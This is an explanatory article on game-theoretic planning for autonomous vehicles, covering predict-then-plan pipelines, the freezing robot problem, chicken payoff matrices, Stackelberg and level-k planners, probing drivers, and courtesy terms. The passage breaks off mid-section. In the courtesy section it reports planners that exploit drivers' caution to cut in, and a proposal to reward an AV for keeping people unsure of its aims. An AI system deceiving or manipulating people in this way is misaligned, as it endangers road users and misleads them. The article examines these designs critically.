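# Game-theoretic models of how autonomous vehicles interact with drivers and pedestrians, and their safety blind spots

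## What game do two road users play when their paths cross?

An autonomous vehicle (AV) drives itself, with or without a safety driver on board. Its planner is the software that chooses its next movements. On an open road, the planner mainly keeps the vehicle in its lane and at a safe distance from others. But at merges, junctions and crossings, two road users often need the same piece of road, and the right movement for each depends on what the other does. Game theory is the mathematics of choices that depend on one another. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have used it to build planners that model the other driver or a pedestrian as a second decision-maker.

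When a car and a pedestrian reach a crossing without signals at the same moment, the best move for each depends on what the other does, and both have to choose at about the same time. The car should brake if the pedestrian steps out, and the pedestrian should wait if the car keeps its speed.

*Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition from Gustav Markkula and colleagues, under which two road users interact when their behaviour seems to reflect the possibility that both intend to occupy the same space at the same time in the near future. Drivers on different arms of a junction with traffic lights usually do not interact in this sense, because the lights determine who goes. Wang and colleagues point out, however, that in a congested lane change, traffic rules forbid a collision but do not specify how drivers should cooperate or compete to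 create a gap. Drivers work that out through social norms, and mostly through the way they move.

### Predict, then plan

Most AV software handles other road users through a fixed sequence of stages, which *INTERACT* (2026) lists as perception, prediction, planning and control. The software detects the objects around the vehicle, predicts where they will go, picks a path that avoids their predicted positions, and steers and brakes to follow it. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every study of robots moving among people before 2010 used the same sequence. The sequence is also practical because engineers can build and test each stage separately.

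Many prediction models forecast each road user independently. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a forecast averages over whatever everyone else might do. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that pedestrians at the crossing step out 90 per cent of the time when a car slows and 2 per cent of the time when it does not, and that one car in three slows. The averaged forecast is then a 31 per cent chance that the pedestrian steps out, which is wrong whether or not the car slows. A planner that relies on this figure will brake. The pedestrian will then probably cross because the car has slowed, and the braking will look justified.

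The vehicle needs to predict what other road users will do in order to plan, but that prediction depends on the plan. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) calls this a circular dependency. Fixing the vehicle's path first and then forecasting how others will respond does not help, because influence still runs in only one direction, as *INTERACT* notes.

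Mustafa and colleagues measured the cost in simulation. They built several planners from the same components and varied only the link between prediction and planning. In a merge into an occupied lane, the predict-then-plan version completed 37.5 per cent of its attempts. A version that forecast the other drivers' responses to each movement it was considering, and kept track of how uncertain those responses were, completed 75 per cent. (The paper gives twenty runs per scenario, but its merge rates are all multiples of one-sixteenth, so the true number behind them was probably sixteen.)

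On a motorway-style on-ramp, the predict-then-plan version was slow, at 11.5 seconds per merge against 8.3, and still crashed in 10 per cent of runs. Three other versions expected drivers to react to the AV but treated the uncertainty more crudely. They crashed in 15 to 25 per cent of runs because they were too confident that the approaching car would yield. The full version did not crash. The samples are small (10 per cent is two crashes), and the simulated drivers followed a formula. Even so, the results give a reason not to assume that a planner that expects humans to react can safely replace one that ignores their reactions.

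Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, gave three existing planners the true future movements of the surrounding traffic and found that they drove no better. In one recorded scene, a planner hit a pedestrian on a crossing when it had the pedestrian's actual path, but avoided the pedestrian when it used its own inaccurate forecast. All three planners already combined prediction and planning to some degree, so the experiment mainly shows how badly they used the information. It is still evidence against the idea that more accurate forecasts would be enough to make planners drive better.

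### The freezing robot problem

Trautman and Krause (2010) made a theoretical argument to the same effect fifteen years earlier, about robots in crowds. *Unfreezing the robot* described what they called the freezing robot problem. Once a scene becomes complex enough, the planner rates every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres, although a workable path usually exists. Trautman and Krause disagreed with the common explanation at the time, which was uncertainty about where each person would go. On that explanation, a forecast for five seconds ahead covers more floor than a forecast for one second, and with enough people the forecasts cover the whole room. Researchers had therefore tried to sharpen the forecast for each person.

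The reasoning appears in full in Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*. The robot looks for the path with the lowest expected cost,

J(r) = ∫ c(r, f) p(f | z) df

where r is the robot's path, f stands for the paths of all the people, z is what the robot has observed so far, and c adds up the length of the path and penalties for collisions. The term p(f | z) is the forecast, and r does not appear in it. Now suppose the forecast is perfect. The integral reduces to the cost of threading a path through a set of known, fixed tracks. Each extra person in the room takes up more of the floor, and nothing the robot does can move anyone aside, so the cheapest path gets worse as the crowd grows. Putting uncertainty back spreads the people over still more floor and can only raise the cost. A robot with perfect foresight would freeze too, given a dense enough crowd.

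Even a few people walking shoulder to shoulder can close off a corridor for such a planner, even if they would move apart to let the robot through. In one run of Trautman's experiments, the robot hit a wall while trying to stay out of everyone's way.

People get through crowds because they adjust to each other, which Trautman and Krause call joint collision avoidance. Trautman added this to the model by treating the robot as one more walker. The model starts with a separate forecast for each walker and multiplies the forecasts by a factor that shrinks whenever two paths come close together. This makes combinations in which everyone shifts slightly to avoid everyone else more probable, and the robot follows its own part of the most probable combination. If someone fails to make room, the accumulating observations outweigh the assumption of cooperation, and the robot goes around them. Trautman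 also considered making the forecast depend on the robot's path, on the assumption that everybody gives way to the robot, but rejected this because it would produce an "overaggressive and potentially dangerous" robot.

Trautman tested the method over 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at busy times. At densities near one person per square metre, the best version performed about as well as human operators steering the robot remotely. A planner without the cooperative factor behaved unsafely more than three times as often. This is good evidence about a small indoor robot, but people's readiness to share space with it is little evidence of how they would act around a car, because a diner who misjudges the robot risks a bump, while a pedestrian who misjudges a car may die.

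### The payoff matrix

The game of chicken fits the road crossing: each side prefers to go while the other yields, and the worst outcome is both going. In each cell of the matrix below, the first number is the car's payoff and the second is the pedestrian's. How the payoffs rank matters more than their size, although a crash has to be far worse than a delay.

| | Pedestrian yields | Pedestrian goes |
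|---|---|---|
| **Car yields** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Car goes** | 2, 0 | −100, −100 |

Neither action is best in all circumstances. Lin and Tian (2025) observe in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* that always-best actions are rare in realistic traffic, which is why analysts look for a Nash equilibrium instead. This is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Formally, if uᵢ is player i's payoff and s* is the equilibrium, then uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ*) for every player i and every alternative strategy sᵢ, where s₋ᵢ* denotes everyone else's equilibrium strategies.

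Two cells pass this test. If the car goes and the pedestrian yields, the car would lower its payoff from 2 to 1 by yielding, and the pedestrian would lower theirs from 0 to −100 by going. The outcome where the pedestrian goes and the car yields is stable for the same reason. Both yielding is not an equilibrium, since either side could raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by going.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random. If the other side goes with probability p, the expected payoff is 2(1 − p) − 100p for going and 1 − p for yielding. The two are equal when p = 1/101. If each side goes with that probability, both go in one of every 10,201 meetings on average.

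The mixed equilibrium is a strange description of traffic, because both sides wait in 98 per cent of meetings. It also gives an odd result when one side has more to lose. Suppose the pedestrian loses 10,000 in a crash and the car still loses only 100. Each side's probability of going has to leave the *other* side indifferent between going and waiting, so the car now goes once in 10,001 meetings while the pedestrian still goes once in 101. The pedestrian, though more vulnerable, would go about a hundred times as often as the car.

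The figure of 1/101 is more useful as a threshold. Going is the better reply whenever the chance that the other side goes is below 1/101, so a pedestrian with these payoffs has to be about 99 per cent sure that the car will stop. The car's policy is the rule that maps each situation to an action, which others observe in practice as its driving behaviour. If the car is known always to yield, the pedestrian gets 2 by going and 1 by waiting, so going is always the best reply and the car always gets 0. The planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball has predicted that pedestrians will treat AVs this way. But the pedestrian must be nearly certain that the car will yield. If the car has a one-in-fifty chance of failing to notice the pedestrian, going is worth −0.04 and waiting 0.98, so the pedestrian should wait.

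Because the matrix has two stable outcomes, it cannot be used to predict which one will occur. Priority rules and signals exist partly to choose between them. A traffic light that favours each side half the time gives both an average payoff of 1, slightly more than the 100/101 of the mixed equilibrium, and removes the crashes. Without such a device, the two road users can each choose a valid equilibrium and still crash because their choices don't match, a problem that more computing power does not fix. The planner in *Driving is a Game* approximates a Nash equilibrium by repeatedly letting each road user in the model respond in turn to the others' current choices. In a game of chicken, a procedure of this type can settle on "car goes, pedestrian yields" while the real pedestrian is acting on "pedestrian goes, car yields", so both go.

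The matrix also reduces an encounter of several seconds to a single simultaneous choice. Real road users slow down, hesitate, edge forward and change their minds, and much of the later research is about what they can learn or signal in that time.

### Leaders, levels and theory of mind

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits first and a follower responds. The leader has a large advantage in the matrix above. By committing to go, the leader gets 2, because the follower can then only choose between 0 and −100. This works only if the follower sees the commitment and believes it. Some planners cast the AV as leader and the human driver as follower, which brings back the assumption that worried Trautman.

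Level-k models do not assume that people find an equilibrium. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, and each higher level-k player best-responds to a level-(k−1) player. If the level-0 rule is "always go", a level-1 player yields, a level-2 player goes, and the pattern alternates. If two level-2 players meet, both go, since each expects the other to be a level-1 player who yields. A planner that uses this model therefore has to estimate the other person's level, and an error of one level can make it choose the wrong action.

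Theory of mind means inferring another's goals, beliefs or style of reasoning from their behaviour, and using these to predict what they will do. An AV cannot observe any of these directly. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that the vehicle has to act on partial observations and uncertain inferences from movement, context and traffic rules. It can also act to learn what another road user intends. A driver who inches forward during a merge, for example, is partly testing whether the driver behind intends to yield.

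Distelzweig and colleagues write in *Driving is a Game* that game-theoretic planners have seen limited adoption in autonomous driving. Mustafa and colleagues give two reasons to doubt the approach: the computation grows quickly with the number of road users, and people are often less consistent and less rational than the models require. Rahmani and colleagues report that deployed AVs increasingly use methods learned from data, but robotaxi companies do not publish their planners in full, so it is harder to establish what runs inside a commercial vehicle. Researchers can therefore use field data from these vehicles to test how a vehicle behaves, but not to test a named algorithm.

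## How does a car plan if it treats the human as a follower?

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner based on a Stackelberg game, in which the AV is the leader and commits first, and the driver of a nearby car is the follower. The planner predicts how the driver would respond to each candidate plan, then selects the plan whose predicted response serves the AV best. It can move the AV into a lane, relying on the driver behind to slow down, where a predict-then-plan system would wait for a gap.

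In the full game, the car and the human could each try to influence the other. Sadigh (2017) explains in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* that the team simplified this game because no known method could solve it over continuous movements, and because people do not calculate equilibria in everyday tasks.

### Learning what the driver wants

The planner needs a formula for what the driver is trying to achieve. Sadigh and colleagues estimated one by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from recorded behaviour the reward a person seems to pursue. They assumed that the driver's reward at each moment is a weighted sum, r_H = w · φ, of five measurable features, φ: distance from the road edges, distance from the middle of the lane, how far the speed is from the limit, alignment with the road, and closeness to the other car. The weights w express how much the driver cares about each feature.

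To find the weights, the method assumes noisy rationality, meaning that people choose better actions more often, but not always:

P(u_H | x, w) = exp(R_H(x, u_R, u_H)) / ∫ exp(R_H(x, u_R, ũ)) dũ

Here x is the current situation, u_H is the driver's sequence of steering and acceleration, u_R is the AV's sequence, and R_H is the driver's total reward. The integral runs over every sequence ũ that the driver could have chosen. The method then picks the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. For example, if a driver often drives slower to keep a wide gap, the weight on closeness is large compared with the weight on speed.

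All the recordings came from one person in a driving simulator, among automated cars that followed fixed routes. Those cars could not give way, so the recordings contain no case where the driver got another car to make room.

### Choosing a plan by its predicted response

With the driver's reward in hand, the planner solves one optimisation inside another:

u_H*(x, u_R) = argmax R_H(x, u_R, u_H), over all u_H

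u_R* = argmax R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R)), over all u_R

The inner line gives the driver's best response to a given AV plan. The outer line gives the AV plan with the highest reward R_R when the driver responds that way.

Trying every plan would take too long, so the planner starts with one and improves it in small steps. For that it needs to know how a small change in the plan affects its reward:

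dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The last factor is the AV's influence on the driver. It is hard to calculate directly, because u_H* is itself the result of an optimisation. But at the driver's best response, the slope of R_H with respect to u_H is zero, and it must stay zero when the AV's plan changes slightly. Differentiating that condition gives

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

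As a made-up example, suppose the driver's reward is −(h − 10)² − rh, where h is the driver's speed in metres per second and r is how many metres the AV has edged into the driver's lane. The driver's best speed is then 10 − r/2, so each metre of encroachment slows the driver by half a metre per second. The formula gives the same rate of change, −½, without first solving for the best speed. If the AV's reward rises when the driver slows down, this term pushes the plan towards edging in.

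The AV carries out only the first step of its plan, observes what happened and plans again. Replanning lets it react to a driver who has not slowed down, but each new plan still assumes that the driver will accommodate the AV from then on.

The inner optimisation also treats the AV's whole planned path as fixed, as if the driver knew it in advance. Sadigh defends this by arguing that the planning horizon is short enough for people to extrapolate what the AV is doing. She concedes that the model "would certainly not work well in adversarial scenarios".

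### How drivers responded

Sadigh and colleagues tested the planner on ten licensed drivers, each with at least two years' experience, in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a view of the road from above. In the control condition, the AV's reward covered only safe, fast driving. In the experimental conditions, they added a term that rewarded a particular effect on the human driver.

| Effect added to the AV's reward | What the AV did | What drivers did |
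|---|---|---|
| The driver slows down | Merged in front | Drove slower than in the control condition, F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| The driver moves left, or right | Blocked two lanes | Moved left (p < 0.0001) or right (p < 0.001), as intended |
| The driver crosses a junction first | Backed up slightly | Crossed first more often, χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

The researchers did not program any of these manoeuvres. They did specify the effects on the driver, but merging in front of a driver also emerged when the AV's only objective was to reach its goal faster. Reversing at a junction is the most striking result because it looks like a courteous signal, even though the planner has no model of communication.

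Drivers reacted in the intended direction, though their reactions differed somewhat from the model's predictions. The statistics do not measure how safe the manoeuvres were, and a driver in a simulator has little to lose by misjudging one.

The car's influence weakens with repetition. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022), 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator each met a Stackelberg-planned car 36 times, on a highway, at a junction and at a roundabout. People yielded at first, then learned to ignore the car or drive around it. Online participants passed it more often in the last encounter than in the first, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded even at the start. Simulator drivers got further along the road by the last encounter in all three settings. They had practised alone until they reached expert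 scores, so better handling of the controls probably does not explain the change.

Sagheb and colleagues had rewarded their car for slowing people down, which gave people a reason to get past it. An AV that merges only when it needs to might keep its influence for longer. Even so, the drivers' behaviour changed between the first encounter and the thirty-sixth, while the planner kept using the same model of them. In a follow-up with 30 encounters per setting, *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), the car again influenced people at the start.

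### Probing a driver to learn their style

The 2016 planner used one set of weights for everybody. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, extended it to estimate the weights of the particular driver it meets. The extended planner holds a probability b(θ) for each candidate set of weights θ, and updates it after every action by the driver:

b_{t+1}(θ) ∝ b_t(θ) · P(u_H | x, u_R, θ)

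The AV's reward also includes a term for learning, λ[H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1})]. H(b_t) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the planner's belief about the driver's type at time t. It is zero when the planner is sure of the type. The weight λ sets how much learning counts relative to safety and progress.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner assigns equal probability to an attentive and a distracted driver. If the AV stays in its lane, both types drive on, so the probabilities don't change. If it nudges towards the driver's lane, an attentive driver brakes 90 per cent of the time and a distracted one 30 per cent. Braking raises the probability that the driver is attentive from 50 to 75 per cent, and a failure to brake lowers it to 12.5 per cent. The nudge is useful because the two types respond to it differently.

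The AV probed the driver by nudging towards the next lane, braking lightly in front of them, or inching forward at a junction. Sadigh and colleagues programmed none of these probes by hand. In one simulation, the AV slowed and moved aside to find out whether a driver wanted to merge. This helped the driver merge sooner, although the AV had no reward for helping.

Eight people aged 21 to 26 took part in the user study, paying attention to the road in some runs and playing a phone game in others. Averaged over the probing and passive versions of the planner, the estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones, where 0.5 would mean both states were equally likely. Probing gave significantly better estimates than passive watching in both conditions. When the driver was distracted, the AV typically retreated to its own lane or stopped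 inching forward.

Testing whether drivers are paying attention by moving in front of them is risky. Sadigh reports that in the experiments, the basic reward for safety and progress sometimes led the AV dangerously close to the other car, and even into collisions. The model of distraction was also crude. The researchers lowered the weight on avoiding collisions, which describes a driver who cares less about crashing, although a driver looking at a phone cares just as much and hasn't seen the car.

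A planner that only watches a driver can misjudge what the driver wants. Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, simulated a driver who wanted to travel at 25 metres per second but was following an AV that started at 20. After 50 seconds, a planner that only watched put the driver's desired speed at 19.86, because the driver could not go faster than the AV in front. A planner that varied its own driving to provoke reactions estimated 23.56. Other planners infer how deeply a driver reasons, or how much weight the driver gives to other people's interests.

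### What a pure follower leaves out

Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, including Sadigh and two of her 2016 co-authors, criticised the follower model in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). They argued that it reverses the mistake of predict-then-plan by assuming that the human treats the AV's path as fixed and adapts to it, without ever trying to make the AV give way. The model also assumes that the human can see or exactly predict that path, which is unrealistic except over very short periods. Planning on these assumptions can make an AV too aggressive.

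Their alternative uses two planners. A strategic planner covers the next five seconds in ten half-second steps, using a simplified description of the two cars. A trajectory planner then computes the detailed steering and acceleration for the next half-second.

The strategic game is still a Stackelberg game, but the AV commits only to its next action. The human sees that action and responds, and then both choose again from the resulting situation. Game theorists call this a feedback Stackelberg game. If the human refuses to make room, the AV can take that into account in its later choices.

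Fisac and colleagues solved the game by dynamic programming, which starts at the end and works backwards. For each possible situation s at each step, the calculation runs as follows:

1. For each AV action a and human action h, add the human's immediate reward to the value of the situation that would follow. Call the total Q_H(s, a, h).
2. Convert these totals into probabilities, P(h | s, a) ∝ exp(β Q_H(s, a, h)). The number β, the inverse temperature, sets how reliably the human picks the better action. At β = 0 the human chooses at random.
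3. Calculate the AV's expected reward for each of its actions, using those probabilities and the value of each situation that could follow.
4. Store the best AV action and its value, then move back one step.

The richer version of the simplified description tracks only the distance between the cars, their difference in speed and the position of each across the road. This gives a grid of 226,800 situations, few enough that Fisac and colleagues could compute their values in advance and store them in a table. The trajectory planner's plan covers half a second. The planner adds the reward for that plan to the stored value of the situation in which the plan ends. It can therefore accept a slightly lower reward now, for example by changing lanes, to reach a better position later.

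They compared this planner with the half-second planner alone on a simulated two-lane highway. When the AV started behind a car in the next lane and had to merge into that lane, the half-second planner overtook but did not merge, while the combined planner did both. When the AV started behind the other car in the same lane, the half-second planner accelerated, then braked and stayed behind. A version of the combined planner, which assumed the other driver would stay in lane, changed lanes, passed and returned.

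Fisac and colleagues extended the short-range planner's horizon to two seconds and started its search from several different manoeuvres, but the car still failed to overtake. Behind a driver who kept to 24 metres per second, the car had to brake abruptly to avoid a collision, because at every step the planner predicted that the driver would accelerate as hard as possible over the next second.

Fisac and colleagues also put the influence term ∂u_H*/∂u_R from the 2016 planner back into their own trajectory planner. In the difficult merge, the AV then cut in before it had passed the other car, and the two collided. In some other situations the term made no difference. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later overview of the Sadigh team's research, describes the influencing manoeuvres as "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer". The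 merge was a setting where they were not safer, but the tests covered only a few scenarios with a simulated driver, so they do not show how often such manoeuvres fail.

The planner built by Fisac and colleagues also drove aggressively. It reached 39.94 metres per second (about 144 km/h) to overtake, nearly 5 metres per second above its target speed. In a version that allowed for the other driver changing lanes, the AV first drove up close behind to press the driver to move over, and overtook in the other lane if that failed. Fisac and colleagues point out that aggression depends on the objective the designer chooses. They had rewarded the AV for being ahead, and a better model of the human made it more effective at increasing its reward.

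### How sure does the AV have to be?

The AV's plan also depended on β, its confidence in its model of the human. Fisac's planner overtook when β was 1 but stayed behind when β was below 0.3, because a lower β made the modeled human more likely to do something unexpected and cause a crash.

The payoff matrix for the game of chicken shows how much confidence a leader needs. If the AV leads by yielding, the human takes the space and the AV gets 0. If it leads by going, it gets 2 when the human yields and −100 when the human does not. If the human fails to yield with probability q, the AV's expected payoff from going is

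2(1 − q) − 100q = 2 − 102q

Going first is better than waiting only if q is below 2/102, or about 2 per cent. When both sides choose at once, the threshold is roughly half that, 1/101, because a road user who waits gets 1 if the other also waits.

A crash penalty of only fifty times the benefit of going first is unrealistically low. If the penalty is one million times the benefit, the threshold becomes 2/1,000,002, or about two in a million. To establish with 95 per cent confidence that drivers fail to yield less often than that, researchers would have to watch about 1.5 million drivers in a row yield, so a study of ten people is far too small.

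Modeling the human as noisily rational does not fill this gap. When the AV is already going, the human in this game gets 0 for yielding and −100 for going. With β at 1, the model puts the chance that the human goes at about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 in 10⁴⁴. Even with β at 0.3, the chance is around one in ten trillion. A larger crash penalty lowers it further, because the model assumes that people avoid errors more reliably when the penalty is larger. Drivers who have not noticed the AV are not comparing payoffs, so a larger penalty does not make them more likely to yield.

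The threshold applies in full only once the AV can no longer back out. Early in a merge, a wrong guess about the other driver may cause no more than a second's delay. In the simulator experiment in *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023), people drove up to a T-junction, and the AV made an emergency stop if neither car stopped voluntarily. Being able to back out like this makes a failed attempt much less serious, but it also weakens the commitment that a leader's advantage depends on, because a driver who knows that the AV will eventually stop has less reason to yield.

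### Courtesy as an answer to manipulation

A planner that cuts in because it expects the other driver to brake is using that driver's caution for its own benefit, even if nobody gets hurt. One charge against such planners is therefore that they manipulate people. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observed that the newer game-theoretic planners had begun to cut people off and inch forward at junctions to go first. They proposed to make the AV count the inconvenience it causes:

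C_R = C_self + λ_c · max{0, C_H − C_alt}

C_self is the AV's ordinary cost for safety, speed and comfort. C_H is the human driver's cost under the AV's plan, and C_alt is what that cost would have been in some alternative case. The weight λ_c sets how courteous the AV is. The AV incurs a penalty for leaving the driver worse off than in the alternative, but gets no bonus for leaving them better off. Sun and colleagues based this asymmetry on the finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

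In simulated lane changes, a larger courtesy weight λ_c made the AV leave a bigger gap, so the driver behind braked less or not at all. If that driver was going slightly faster, the AV merged behind instead. When turning left across the path of an oncoming car, an AV without the courtesy term turned at once and forced the other driver to brake, while an AV with the term waited in the middle of the junction.

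The choice of alternative can decide who goes first. Sun and colleagues tested three on a human driver turning right into the path of an approaching AV: the AV is absent, it does everything it can to help the driver, or it carries on as before. Under the first two, a courteous AV slowed down and let the driver turn. Under the third, it went first and incurred no penalty, because the driver would have had to wait for it anyway. By that third standard, an AV that is already driving assertively can continue to do so and still count as courteous. The courtesy term needs a prior judgement about who is entitled to the space, which normally comes from right-of-way rules.

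Courtesy to one driver can also inconvenience another. In another simulation, the AV had a second car behind it and had to use the oncoming lane to get around a parked obstruction. With a high enough λ_c, the AV first reversed to block the car behind, so that the oncoming driver could pass undisturbed. Sun and colleagues doubted that this would be practical on a real road.

They also tested whether people drive as if their own cost function included such a term. They took 153 lane changes from video of Interstate 80 in California, fitted the cost function to 100 and tested it on the other 53. With the courtesy term, the simulated lane changes were closer to what the drivers had done and left more room for the car behind. But courtesy may not be the drivers' motive, since a driver who fears being hit from behind also leaves room. Adding the term also cut the fitted weight on speed by a factor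 of about 100, so the weights depend heavily on which features the researchers include.

The courtesy term partly answers this criticism. It penalises the AV for inconveniencing the driver, and the designer can set that penalty high. But Sun's planner still models the human as a follower who knows the AV's plan, so it can underestimate the harm when the human does not respond as predicted. The courtesy term also does not penalise deception in itself. To keep an AV's influence from wearing off, Sagheb and colleagues proposed rewarding it for keeping people unsure of its aims, including whether avoiding a collision is one of them. A courtesy term would penalise that only to the extent that it increased the driver's measured inconvenience.

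### Solving the game in real time

Fisac and colleagues had to solve their strategic game in advance, but by 2026 at least one team could solve a two-player driving game while the car was moving. In *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026) tested their solver in a self-driving Renault Zoé against a human driver on a track near Versailles. The solver took an average of 20 to 49 milliseconds, depending on how many candidate manoeuvres it considered. That would fit within the 100-millisecond time step of Fisac's trajectory planner.

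Their planner treats neither driver as the leader. It looks for a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which the plans open to each driver depend on what the other does, because two cars cannot occupy the same space. The solver scores each pair of plans by adding the most each driver could gain by switching. In the game of chicken, the score is 200 if both go, 2 if both yield, and 0 at the two equilibria, where one goes and the other yields.

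A score of zero therefore does not determine who should go first. The solver also checks only a random sample of alternative plans, so the score can be zero even when a better plan exists outside the sample. On the track, both cars turned left at a junction without signals. In one scenario, the AV slowed to about 2 metres per second and crossed after the human had cleared the junction. In the other, it crossed while the human was still well short of the junction. Neither scenario tested what happens when both cars arrive together and neither yields.

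The search grows quickly as vehicles are added. In *Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, Käfer, Khalil and colleagues (2026) handled several vehicles on a simulated highway by updating one vehicle's plan at a time, choosing its best route while holding the others' plans fixed. To show that the updates converge, they assumed that each vehicle's cost depends only on its own speed, lane and effort, and that vehicles affect one another only through the rules against collisions. Under this assumption, the total cost never rises from one update to the next if each update is exact. The assumption also rules out a courtesy term, because an AV's cost cannot include the delay it causes another driver.

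## How do planners estimate how a person reasons and what they want?

The planners in the previous section mostly assume that every driver reasons the same way, by choosing the best response to whatever the AV does. At most, they estimate whether a driver is attentive or how much the driver cares about speed. But two drivers who are equally eager to cross a junction may still act differently, because one expects the AV to go and the other expects it to stop. They may also differ in how much they mind holding someone else up. Some planners try to estimate these differences from how a person drives.

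### Level-k drivers

Nan Li, Ilya Kolmanovsky, Anouck Girard and colleagues at the University of Michigan have built several driving models on level-k reasoning. In each model, a level-0 driver ignores how other drivers will respond, and a driver at any higher level chooses the best response to drivers one level below.

Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation*, applied this to a three-lane motorway. Their level-0 driver brakes when the car ahead gets too close, otherwise holds a steady speed, and never changes lanes. They trained a simulated level-1 driver by trial and error in traffic made up of level-0 cars, then trained a level-2 driver in traffic made up of level-1 cars. The simulated drivers saw only whether nearby cars were close, at a medium distance or far away, and whether each gap was shrinking,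 because people cannot measure distances exactly.

*Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses a different level-0 rule for junctions without signals, in which the driver treats every other vehicle as a stationary obstacle. A stationary car that has not reached the crossing point is not in the way, so the level-0 driver goes. A level-1 driver expects this and holds back, while a level-2 driver goes because they expect others to hold back.

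In the junction model, a level-k driver picks the sequence of actions u that maximises

Σ γ^τ R(s_τ, u_τ, v_τ), summed over τ = 0, …, N − 1

where s_τ is the traffic situation τ steps ahead, R is the reward for safety and progress, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The v_τ are the actions that level-(k−1) drivers would take. The horizon N is four steps of a quarter of a second, so each driver plans one second ahead, carries out the first step and plans again.

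A higher level does not mean a better or more aggressive driver. Level-2 drivers are aggressive at these junctions only because the level-0 rule is aggressive. If level-0 drivers always yielded, level-1 drivers would go and level-2 drivers would yield.

### What a wrong estimate costs

The matrix for the game of chicken shows what happens when levels are mismatched. If level-0 drivers always go, level-1 drivers yield to avoid losing 100, and level-2 drivers go to get 2 instead of 1. When drivers of these two levels meet, the payoffs are as follows:

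| | Second driver is level-1 | Second driver is level-2 |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver is level-1** | Both wait: 1, 1 | Second goes: 0, 2 |
| **First driver is level-2** | First goes: 2, 0 | Collision: −100, −100 |

Two level-1 drivers can get stuck because each wrongly expects the other to go, and two level-2 drivers can collide because each relies on the other to stop. In simulations by Tian and colleagues, three level-2 cars collided at a crossroads, a T-junction and a roundabout, and three level-1 cars got stuck at the T-junction. When one level-2 car met two level-1 cars, all three got through. The researchers chose the starting positions to illustrate these cases, but level-2 cars among other level-2 cars still had the lowest success rate when starting positions were random.

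An AV that mistakes a level-1 driver for a level-2 driver waits when it could have gone and loses 1 point, while the opposite mistake makes it go and lose 100. Planners should therefore treat the two errors differently, but the adaptive planners that Tian and colleagues built respond to whichever level is more probable. If the driver had a 51 per cent chance of being level-1 and a 49 per cent chance of being level-2, such a planner would go. Its expected payoff would be 0.51 × 2 − 0.49 × 100, or about −48, compared with 0.51 for waiting. Going is better only if the chance that the driver is level-2 is below 1/101.

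As with the Stackelberg planner, this threshold applies in full only once the AV can no longer stop. Until then, the planner can revise its estimate several times a second.

### Updating the estimate from movement

The planner in Tian, Li and colleagues (2018), *Adaptive Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicle Control at Roundabouts*, considers two types of driver, cautious (level-1) and aggressive (level-2). At each step, it works out what each type would do and compares this with what the driver did. If both types would have done the same thing, the action is uninformative. Otherwise, the planner updates P, the probability that the driver is aggressive:

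P_{t+1} = (1 − β)P_t + βm_t

Here m_t is 1 if the action looked aggressive and 0 if it looked cautious. The step size β is 0.6, so one aggressive action always raises P to at least 0.6, and one cautious action always lowers it to 0.4 or less. The planner changes its prediction at 0.5, so the prediction depends only on the driver's latest informative action.

This lets the planner respond quickly when people change their minds. In one test, a person accelerated towards the roundabout, realised how close the AV was and slowed down. The planner switched its estimate from aggressive to cautious, and the AV went first. But it would also have switched if the person had only eased off for a moment before accelerating again. The 2019 junction planner updates its estimate more gradually. In one simulation, it took so long to identify a driver as cautious that both cars stayed at the entrance to a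 roundabout.

Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory*, described updates of this kind as heuristic. They used Bayes' rule instead, as Sadigh's probing planner did for a driver's reward weights:

b_{t+1}(k) ∝ b_t(k) · P(u | x, k)

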